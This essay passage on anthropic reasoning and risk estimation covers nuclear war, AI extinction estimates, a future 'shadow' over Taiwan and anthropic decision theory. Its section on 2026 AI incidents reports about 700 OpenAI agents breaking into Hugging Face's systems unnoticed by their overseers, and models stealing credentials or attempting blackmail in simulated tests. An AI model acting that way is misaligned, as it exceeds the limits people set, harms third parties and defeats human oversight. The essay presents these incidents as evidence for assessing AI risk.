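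A more careful approach is to break the path to war into steps. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, do this for false alarms in the United States and Russia. They combine a fault tree, which shows how separate failures could lead to war, with a model in which alarms arrive at random. This lets them use evidence about each step, such as how warning systems work and how long leaders have to decide. But the later steps have never happened, so their probabilities still depend heavily on judgement. Baum and colleagues do not give an overall probability because they think that would take more detailed analysis than one paper can provide.

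*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) considers nuclear wars that start from a crisis, from an accident or misperception, and from a conventional war, and concludes that the expected chance of nuclear war over 66 years was more than 50 per cent. A constant risk of about 1 per cent a year would give a chance of one half. Even if every such war had been certain to kill everyone, the choice of anthropic principle could then change the odds between that risk and a negligible one by at most a factor of two. The uncertainty about how incidents escalate is larger than that.

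The choice of anthropic principle would matter more if crises were much more dangerous. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* considers a civilisation with a 50% chance of surviving each nuclear crisis. Its chance of surviving 70 independent crises would be below one in 10²¹. If each of our 13 incidents had been that dangerous, our chance of surviving them all would have been 1 in 8,192. Someone who takes survival as given, and believes that any nuclear war would kill everyone, can still think the danger was that high. On the other principles, our survival is strong evidence that the danger was lower.

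Another difficulty is that the danger has varied a great deal, as Hellman recognises, although he uses a constant yearly risk for the era of nuclear deterrence. Such a model can describe the average risk since 1945, but we can't use it, or any of the anthropic principles, to predict whether the next decade will resemble a quiet period or October 1962.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

The differences between recent estimates of the risk from AI are far larger than any effect of the shadow. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was giving a personal view and considers the risk from current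 models low. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

The most systematic recent figures are about a less extreme outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The results, from late spring 2026, appear in insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. An older study by the institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed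 sharply about the danger and asked about an "existential catastrophe", a broader category than extinction.

| Who | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | All humans die | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | All humans die | Next decade | About 10% |
| AI experts, median | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Superforecasters, median | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
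| Concerned group in the older study | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the older study | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |

Extinction would also mean losing more than a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability than this lesser catastrophe. The median expert's probability of extinction by 2050 should therefore be 2 per cent or less, compared with Hubinger's 10 per cent or more for a shorter period.

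None of these figures is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone can expect it within five years and still think it will probably be safe. But timing and risk are related. When the institute asked its forecasters to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups roughly doubled their probabilities of a catastrophe.

Surveys of concern are also easy to confuse with estimates of risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK) describes another survey, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. These results are compatible, since a researcher may give extinction a probability of 5 per cent, want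 to slow development because of it, and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

Some critics think the estimates are based on too little evidence to be useful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her objection applies to confident low estimates as well as high ones, because nobody has a record of extinctions to check either against.

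### Why survival so far says so little about AI

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction from AI was 0.01 per cent five years ago and has doubled every year since. The total risk over those five years is about 0.3 per cent. If the yearly risk keeps doubling, the total over the next five years is almost 10 per cent.

An alternative hypothesis is that the risk stays at 0.01 per cent a year. Survival so far favours this constant risk by only about 1.003 to 1, because humanity was almost certain to survive the past five years on either hypothesis. Someone who takes survival as given discards this evidence, but that makes no practical difference. If the two hypotheses had agreed about the past and differed only about systems not yet built, survival would not have favoured either.

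The constant-rate model therefore fails here whichever anthropic principle is right. It assumes that the yearly risk was the same in the past as it will be in the future. This may be reasonable for volcanoes, because old and new ones may be similar enough. But a superintelligent AI would be dangerous because of abilities that today's systems lack, so our experience with today's systems doesn't show how dangerous it would be. Hubinger's low estimate for current models and high estimate for the next decade are therefore consistent.

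To estimate how fast the danger from AI is rising, a risk assessor has to look at what AI systems can do, how they behave, and how well people can control them. Whether she counts survival as evidence will hardly affect her estimate. The doomsday and Great Filter arguments, including what the filter argument implies about AIs that spread through space, could still change it if she accepts them.

### The AI incidents of 2026

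In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, the Los Angeles Times reports. The company was Hugging Face. According to insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in as it happened. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

We can count these non-fatal incidents without an anthropic correction, because a break-in of this kind had almost no effect on whether anyone would be alive to read about it. The 700 agents were acting together, so they count as one incident, just as the close calls of autumn 1962 were not four independent tests of nuclear deterrence. Some incidents may go undetected. An increase from one year to the next could also mean that companies are running more agents or disclosing more, so incidents per test or per hour of use would be more informative than a total.

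The Hugging Face break-in shows that groups of agents can coordinate to get around the limits people set for them, and that the people in charge may not notice in time. It is stronger evidence of this than the experiments Financial Express describes, in which models stole credentials or attempted blackmail in simulated environments, because the agents in the break-in reached a real company's systems.

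Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control, and that such incidents are five times as likely if it is. One incident then raises that probability to 36 per cent. If she puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent when control is very hard and 1 per cent when it isn't, her overall estimate of the risk rises from about 3 per cent to about 8 per cent. These figures are the same under every anthropic principle, except FNC in an extremely large universe. But her overall estimate depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure, and the incident provides very little evidence about that figure.

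She can learn very little from the fact that no incident has led to extinction, either. If ten independent incidents each had the same chance of killing everyone, and survival counts as evidence, surviving all ten would rule out only chances above 26 per cent. Even surviving a thousand would not rule out a chance of 0.3 per cent each. These limits would apply only to systems like the ones that caused the incidents.

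An AI that carried out a break-in would still have to take many more steps to cause extinction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much more capable AI might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who works on machine learning and biology, replied that making a virus requires many delicate steps in the right order and that the attempt would be more likely to fail. Evidence about those steps would help connect the incidents to extinction, as a fault tree connects false alarms to nuclear war. A fault tree for AI is much harder to draw because the abilities of future systems are also uncertain.

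### The future shadow and Taiwan

Some writers extend the anthropic shadow into the future. If our descendants will find that humanity survived advanced AI, perhaps we should already expect events that make survival more likely. The usual example is a war over Taiwan, which could delay AI by destroying the factories that make the most advanced computer chips.

Miller and Turchin base this idea on quantum immortality, the view that if reality branches so that every quantum outcome happens somewhere, a person should expect always to find herself in a branch where she is alive. In their thought experiment, someone guesses the tenth digit of π before going to sleep. She will survive the night only if her guess is right or seven coins all land heads. She has a 10 per cent chance of guessing correctly, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128. If she wakes up, she should be about 93 per cent sure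 that her guess was right. But if she is certain now that she will wake up, it seems she should already be that confident, which is absurd.

One response is that future events are visible in advance if they help a person survive. Miller and Turchin call this a "future anthropic shadow" and say that they have not proved it. Even on their reasoning, it only weakly supports expecting a lucky interruption to AI. They compare a 10 per cent chance that AI was never a threat with a 1 in 128 chance that luck saves humanity. A survivor should then think there is about a 93 per cent chance that AI was never a threat.

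The simpler reply to the puzzle, that nobody can condition on surviving a night that hasn't happened yet, also applies to a war over Taiwan. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a war that delays AI, and humanity has a 75 per cent chance of surviving AI if the war happens and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. The war will then have happened in 27 per cent of the worlds where humanity survives, so historians in those worlds will see such wars more often than the original 20 per cent because of survivorship bias. But people living before the war exist whether or not it happens, so ordinary conditioning, SIA and FNC all leave its probability at 20 per cent.

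SSA also gives 20 per cent if the reference class contains only people who have lived up to now. If the class includes future people, and a world that survives will have a thousand times as many people in total as one that doesn't, then people at our stage are a much smaller share of the surviving worlds. SSA instead lowers the probability of the war to 11 per cent. This is the doomsday argument again, which here lowers the probability of events that would save us.

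To get 27 per cent before the war, one has to favour worlds with more people and then ignore the evidence of living early in them, which none of the four principles allows. Miller and Turchin describe a rule like this, in which a person is drawn from whole histories instead of from moments within them. In the coin toss that creates ten or a hundred people, someone following this rule would favour the large world because it has more people, and would favour it just as strongly after seeing the 7 on her door.

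akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, suggests a different mechanism, which is that surviving civilisations may simulate their own past. There would then be more people with experiences like ours in surviving worlds, and SIA could favour histories that include a war. But this depends on the simulations being numerous and faithful to history, and a follower of SIA would also have to conclude that she is probably in one. Without simulations, being remembered by later people does not add anyone in our position.

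The effect also depends on the length of the delay. The essay estimates that a conventional war between the United States and China would delay human-level AI by perhaps five years. In a comment on it, Turchin objected that the effect would require a delay of about a thousand years, so that many more observers could live at roughly our level of technology. The rule of weighting whole histories supports his objection. Suppose that observers at our level of technology have existed for fifty years, and that AI would kill everyone after the delay anyway. Five extra years would then increase the number of such observers by only about a tenth, raising the probability of war from 20 to 22 per cent.

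*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives ordinary reasons to worry about Taiwan, including China's military build-up, its purpose-built invasion barges and its landing exercises with civilian ferries. In May 2025, according to akarlin, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 13 per cent. One war would not show whether the future shadow or these ordinary causes were responsible. There would be evidence for the future shadow only if, across many forecasts, events that slow AI kept happening more often than well-informed people had predicted.

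## Acting while the choice of principle is open

A government deciding how much to spend on early-warning systems cannot wait for philosophers to agree on how people should reason from their own existence. The choice of principle barely changes what we can conclude about AI from a few years of survival, but for other hazards it can make an estimate several times higher or lower. The Cold War example with 100 planets is a good test of how to decide when the choice matters this much.

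Suppose the people on one planet have survived the first crisis, which had a 99 per cent chance of killing them if the shared risk was high and a 10 per cent chance if it was low. They want to know how likely a second crisis is to kill them. At face value, the odds are now 90 to 1 for low risk, so the chance is

(1/91 × 99%) + (90/91 × 10%) = 11%.

Under the full shadow, the odds are still even and the chance is 54.5 per cent. SSA gives 11.8 per cent if its reference class contains everyone who has lived on these planets to date, so the full shadow is the outlier.

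### Shared conclusions and full ranges

The most cautious rule is to use only conclusions that every principle supports. In this example, all the figures are at least 11 per cent, so an assessor can recommend any precaution that would be worth taking at 11 per cent. That recommendation holds however much weight each principle gets, because any weighted average of the figures is also at least 11 per cent. Grace relied on the same kind of agreement when she argued that people should raise their estimates before settling the dispute, and Bostrom's test of changing the reference class applies the idea within SSA.

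But this rule doesn't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 20 per cent. It also lets any one principle block a conclusion, however odd that principle's other consequences are. If the assessor includes FNC, under which no experiment counts as evidence in a universe full of duplicates, then almost no conclusion about such a universe will hold under every principle.

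She could instead report the whole range, from 11 to 54.5 per cent. This is useful when several people will rely on her work, since each can check whether the range crosses the level of risk at which their decision would change. However, the range depends on which views she includes. If low risk also means a vast future population, and SSA's reference class includes those future people, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of high risk and the top of the range rises to 91 per cent. The range alone is also not enough to decide what to do. A government that always prepares for the highest figure bases its decisions on the most extreme view, even if hardly anyone believes it.

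### Averaging the answers

Another option is to weight each answer by one's credence in the principle behind it. If the assessor has a credence of 10 per cent in the full shadow and 90 per cent in the face-value reading, her estimate is

(0.1 × 54.5%) + (0.9 × 11%) = 15%.

This gives her a single figure to compare with other risks, and it works well when the principles give similar estimates. When one estimate is far from the rest, even a small credence in that principle has a large effect on the figure. Here the shadow gets a tenth of the weight but contributes more than a third of the figure. A credence of 25 per cent in it would raise the figure to 22 per cent, and a credence of 50 per cent would raise it to 33 per cent.

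The effect is much larger for rare hazards. Suppose the face-value risk is one in a million and an outlying principle puts it at one in a hundred. An assessor with a credence of 1 per cent in that principle gets an average risk of about one in 10,000, a hundred times the face-value figure. Nearly all of that average comes from the outlying principle, and she could easily have given it a credence of 0.1 or 3 per cent instead.

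She can avoid some of this false precision by starting from the decision and working out the credence that would change it. In the Cold War example, a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20 per cent is worth taking only if her credence in the full shadow is above 21 per cent. She may have no idea whether her credence is 3 per cent or 8, but still be confident that it is below 21.

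### Whether a principle is a kind of hypothesis

Statisticians often average over models, giving more weight to those that assigned a higher probability to what then happened. If the assessor treats anthropic principles this way, surviving the first crisis has the strange effect of raising her estimate of the risk. On the face-value reading, the chance of surviving was 45.5 per cent, halfway between 1 and 90. The full shadow takes survival as given, which amounts to assigning it a probability of 100 per cent. Updating on survival would therefore raise her credence in the shadow from 10 to about 20 per cent, and her estimate of the risk from 15 to 19.5 per cent.

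The shadow would gain this credence only because survival counts as certain under it. A longer record of survival would raise the credence further without showing that this is the right way to reason. An assessor who averages over principles should therefore keep her credences in them fixed as such evidence comes in, although she would update her credences in rival theories about volcanoes.

Uncertainty about moral theories is a closer comparison. People who are unsure which moral theory is right can't run an experiment to find out, and some philosophers propose that they weight each theory's recommendations by their credence in it. One objection is that different theories may measure value on incomparable scales. Anthropic principles avoid this problem because they all give probabilities. But an anthropic principle, like a moral theory, can dominate a decision if its claims are extreme enough,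 even when it is given very little credence.

Like Garisto, Burock (2025) holds in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that the right weighting depends on how the sampling works. He thinks anthropic puzzles arise because nobody has specified a sampling process.

If he is right, an assessor who gives SSA a credence of 10 per cent is making a judgement about a method of reasoning, not about any process that happened. Averaging still isn't meaningless, because she can be unsure how she ought to reason. But she should present her weights separately from her evidence about the hazard.

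### Choosing a policy without settling the probabilities

A person may be able to decide what to do without choosing an anthropic principle. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks which policy a person would want everyone in her position to follow. To answer this, he uses only the ordinary chances, such as 1/2 for a fair coin, and the person's values.

In one version of his main example, a machine creates one person after heads and two identical people in separate rooms after tails. A seller offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and they have to decide how much to pay for it. Since the two people after tails are identical, they will make the same decision. If the price is x, someone who values total welfare expects a gain of

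½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

because one person loses x after heads and two people gain 1 − x after tails. She should buy at any price below £2/3. Someone who values average welfare counts the gain after tails only once, so her expected gain is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, and she should pay no more than £1/2.

The result for selfish people depends on what they count as themselves. Suppose the person created after heads could equally well have been either of the two people who exist after tails. One kind of selfish person gives no value to a world where the other person exists instead of her, while another kind counts an identical person in her place as herself.

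| What she values | Result after heads | Result after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, not an identical replacement | −x or 0, equally likely | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself or an identical replacement | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

One would expect a price of £2/3 from a follower of SIA, who gives tails a probability of 2/3, and £1/2 from a follower of SSA. But all four people in the table agree that the coin was fair, and they differ only in what they value.

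Their bets therefore don't reveal which principle they accept. A causal decision theorist counts only what her own choice brings about, while an evidential decision theorist also counts what it indicates about the choices of people like her. Armstrong notes that a causal theorist who accepts SIA generally makes the same decisions as an evidential theorist who accepts SSA. In this example, both would pay up to £2/3 if they valued total welfare and up to £1/2 if they valued the average. The causal theorist thinks tails is more likely, while the evidential theorist thinks her choice counts twice if the coin landed tails. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies whether a causal theorist's beliefs can similarly lead her to follow the policy that was best in advance, and requires that those beliefs not depend on what she values.

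Armstrong also finds that someone who values average welfare has to decide whose welfare to include in the average, much as a follower of SSA has to decide who belongs in her reference class. If she also cares about ten people outside the experiment, the highest price she should pay rises from 50 pence to about 65 pence. With many more outsiders, it approaches £2/3.

The doomsday argument looks different from this point of view. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving a danger, and a thousand times as many people will ever live if it does. Someone can choose a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives or one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. If she values average welfare, the coin coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her, because it can pay out even if humanity dies out, and £1 raises the average far more when fewer people ever live. She bets as though humanity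 were doomed, but she still thinks it has an even chance of surviving. Armstrong calls this a quirk of her preferences. Someone who values total welfare would be indifferent between the coupons.

His method can also show what someone would have to value to act on the full shadow. Suppose the survivors of the first crisis on the 100 planets can either face the second one or avoid it by taking a fixed 30 per cent risk of extinction. One planet reaches this choice if the shared risk is high, and 90 do if it is low. On average, about 40.5 planets survive if they all face the crisis, and about 31.9 survive if they all take the fixed risk. Someone who wants as many planets as possible to survive should prefer that they all face the crisis, which is also the right choice if its risk is 11 per cent.

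Someone else might care only about the fraction of the planets reaching the choice that go on to survive. That fraction averages 45.5 per cent if they face the crisis and 70 per cent if they take the fixed risk. She would therefore choose the fixed risk, as a believer in the full shadow would. But her goal gives the one planet that reaches the choice in the high-risk case as much weight as all 90 that reach it in the low-risk case together. It is hard to see why anyone would value planets in this way. If she cared instead about the fraction of all 100 original planets that survive, she would choose to face the crisis.

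Choosing a policy has its own drawbacks. The assessor still needs a prior for high and low risk, and she must take a position on whether total or average welfare matters, which is at least as disputed as the choice between SSA and SIA. Her result is also a decision rather than a probability, so she cannot publish it as a risk estimate for people with other values.

Armstrong's results also apply most clearly to identical people. To extend them, he looks for beliefs about how people's choices are connected that come true if everyone involved holds them. For example, two identical players who both believe they will act alike will do so. People who differ may disagree about how to share the gains from acting together, a problem he leaves open.

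Armstrong's approach also leaves some strange results in place. The presumptuous philosopher will still bet on the larger universe at enormous odds if he values total welfare, because all his counterparts there would win the same bet. Armstrong finds this no odder than any other decision with a tiny probability and a huge payoff. He says a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, but according to his own table, this is true only if the philosopher counts an identical replacement as himself.

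### Betting against the shadow

The two-gun example described earlier gives a simpler reason not to act on the anthropic shadow. A player who ignores her survival as evidence may switch guns, which cuts her chance of surviving both rounds from about 1 in 2 to about 1 in 1,000.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* applies the same reasoning to planets. Suppose we knew that one of two planets in the Solar System had catastrophes far more often than the other, and that the one we evolved on had relatively few in its past. Anyone who counts our survival as evidence would want to stay. If every catastrophe were fatal, someone who took survival as given could learn nothing from our planet's record, so she might move to the other planet for a slightly better climate, even though it is probably the more dangerous one.

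King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, argues more generally that shadow reasoning is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that someone who uses it would reject its advice if she thought through her own goals. He imagines that a player who loses continues to exist in a state he calls "anthropic undeath", with no experiences and no power to act. This state affects the world as death would, and the player values each outcome as much as before. But she now exists whatever happens, so she has no reason to take her survival as given. King concludes that she should reason the same way when losing really does kill her, because nothing she cares about is different.

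One reader objected that a state after death might be pleasant or unpleasant, which would affect her choices. King replied that anthropic undeath begins only after all experience has ended, so any afterlife would come before it.

King also discusses a particle collider that keeps breaking down. Suppose each attempt to start it has a 1 in 10 chance of failing by accident, and five attempts in a row fail. The chance of this is 1 in 100,000 whether the collider is harmless or would destroy the Earth, so the failures are no evidence of danger. But someone who takes survival as given reasons that if the collider were deadly, everyone still alive would have seen only failures. She therefore takes the five failures as evidence favoring a deadly collider over a harmless one by 100,000 to 1.

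Before the first attempt, she would have had no reason to plan to close the collider after five failures, because that plan would close a harmless collider as often as a deadly one. After the failures, she wants to close it for a reason she could have foreseen and rejected. A long run of failures might still be evidence of something, such as a careless cleaning company that keeps damaging the machine.

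A supporter of the anthropic shadow could reply that survival never gives a player information she can use. If every round has the same odds and stakes, surviving can only encourage her to continue, which she would have done anyway if she was willing to start. A reader of King's essay proposed two rounds of Russian roulette with a revolver that has one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. King pointed out that surviving the first round shows there is more than one chamber. The reader accepted this but said the player can learn nothing else.

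In fact, she can learn more, and it can change her decision. Suppose the revolver has either two chambers or six, with equal probability, and she spins the cylinder before each pull. She gets £40 for not playing, £69 if she stops after surviving one round, and £100 if she survives two. If she ignores having survived the first round, she puts her chance of surviving the second at 66.7 per cent and stops. If she counts it, the six-chamber revolver becomes more likely, her chance rises to 70.8 per cent, and she continues. Before the game starts, planning to play both rounds is worth £47.20 on average and planning to stop after one is worth £46, so a player who ignores her survival abandons the better plan.

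Catastrophes also differ from a game that people choose to start, because the people on the 100 planets had no choice about facing the first crisis. If someone had offered them a fixed 30 per cent risk beforehand, they should have accepted it, since their risk was otherwise 54.5 per cent. After surviving, they should refuse the same offer because their risk has fallen to 11 per cent.

A better reply for supporters of the anthropic shadow is that counting survival as evidence can also lead to bad bets. In *Learning Russian Roulette*, a player has fired a six-chamber revolver at her head many times for a dollar a round and has always survived, while about one in six of the other players' rounds were fatal. She considers whether she has faced the same danger as everyone else or she alone is immune. Each survival favours immunity by 6 to 5. Even if she initially gave immunity a one in a billion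 chance, surviving 114 rounds would bring it to about even odds. It seems absurd that she should then keep playing for a dollar a round.

But the chance of surviving 114 rounds by luck is about one in a billion, the same as the probability she initially gave to being immune. If a billion people each tried to play that many rounds, about one would survive by luck. If one in a billion were immune, the survivors would be about equally divided between the immune and the lucky. Most people find the conclusion absurd because they think immunity to bullets is far less likely than one in a billion, so they would need a much longer record of survival to believe in it.

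In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) explains the appeal of the shadow in a similar way. Suppose a friend juggles chainsaws for a few months without an accident and says it must be safe. You would naturally reply that he wouldn't be there to say so if he had died. Dynomight thinks this reply is reasonable because we already had strong reasons to think the hobby was dangerous, and a few months of survival are too little evidence to outweigh them.

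Armstrong argues that bets can't settle which anthropic probability is correct, which suggests one more defence of the anthropic shadow. A supporter could still believe that the next crisis has a 54.5 per cent chance of being fatal, but choose policies as though the chance were 11 per cent. The two guns and King's argument do not refute this position. But anyone who adopts it concedes that the shadow should not affect precautions, and a possible effect on precautions is the main reason an assessor would want to know about the shadow.

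### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor can often avoid the dispute by leaving it until last. She could take these steps in order:

1. State the evidence, how long people were exposed to the hazard, and how uncertain she was about the risk before looking at the record.
2. Calculate the face-value and survival-conditioned estimates from the same prior.
3. Add evidence that does not depend on anyone's survival, such as telescope counts or tests of how a system fails.
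4. Check whether her decision would change anywhere in the range that remains.
5. Work on the choice of principle only if the decision does change, starting with how much credence in the outlying view would be enough to change it.

Confidence in the prior can matter as much as the choice of principle. Dynomight considers someone who in 1962 gave the Cuban missile crisis a 25 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war and expected about four equally severe crises per century, which implies an average risk of 1 per cent a year. After 62 years without nuclear war, her estimate falls to 0.637 per cent if she was very unsure of the original figure, but only to 0.986 per cent if she was nearly certain of it. A very confident prior therefore has almost the same effect as ignoring survival, so two people who seem to disagree about anthropic reasoning may differ only in how confident they were at the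 start.

The second step shows how much the choice of principle matters. For a short record, the limit set by survival chances may already make the two estimates nearly equal.

Estimates of the risk from flood basalts remain far apart. At face value, the chance of one starting in the next century is about 1 in 250,000. If our ancestors had only one chance in ten of surviving each one, conditioning on their survival raises the figure to about 1 in 25,000, and no outside count is available to narrow the range. The gap doesn't affect a government's choice between work on flood basalts and work on nuclear war, because even a nuclear risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

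The range does matter for a monitoring programme that is worth its cost only if the risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 per century. If the assessor weights the two estimates by her credence in each, she should fund the programme if her credence in the survival-conditioned one is above about 17 per cent. Research on past extinctions may make her credence irrelevant. If it showed that our ancestors had at least an even chance of surviving each flood basalt, the survival-conditioned estimate would fall to 1 in 125,000 or less, and the programme would not be worth its cost on either estimate.

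For AI, the assessor can usually stop at the fourth step. In the earlier example of a five-year-old technology, her estimate of the extinction risk for the next year is 1.00 per cent if she counts survival as evidence and 1.05 per cent if she takes it as given. Hardly any decision would depend on that difference. Evidence such as the 2026 incidents could change the estimate far more, so her time is better spent studying that evidence.

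These two estimates leave out the Great Filter argument, but Armstrong's method helps with that too. In the earlier pair of worlds, SIA favours a hard step ahead of us by ten million to one. Suppose every civilisation at our stage took a precaution that raised its chance of spreading through space by a tenth. The average number that spread would rise from 1 to 1.1 in both worlds, because the world with the hard step ahead has ten million times as many civilisations at our stage, each with a ten-millionth of the chance. Someone who wants as many civilisations as possible to spread, and who gave the worlds even odds before applying SIA, should therefore give them equal weight when judging this precaution. If she instead judges a precaution by how much it helps the people alive at our stage, she should give the world with the hard step ahead ten million times as much weight.
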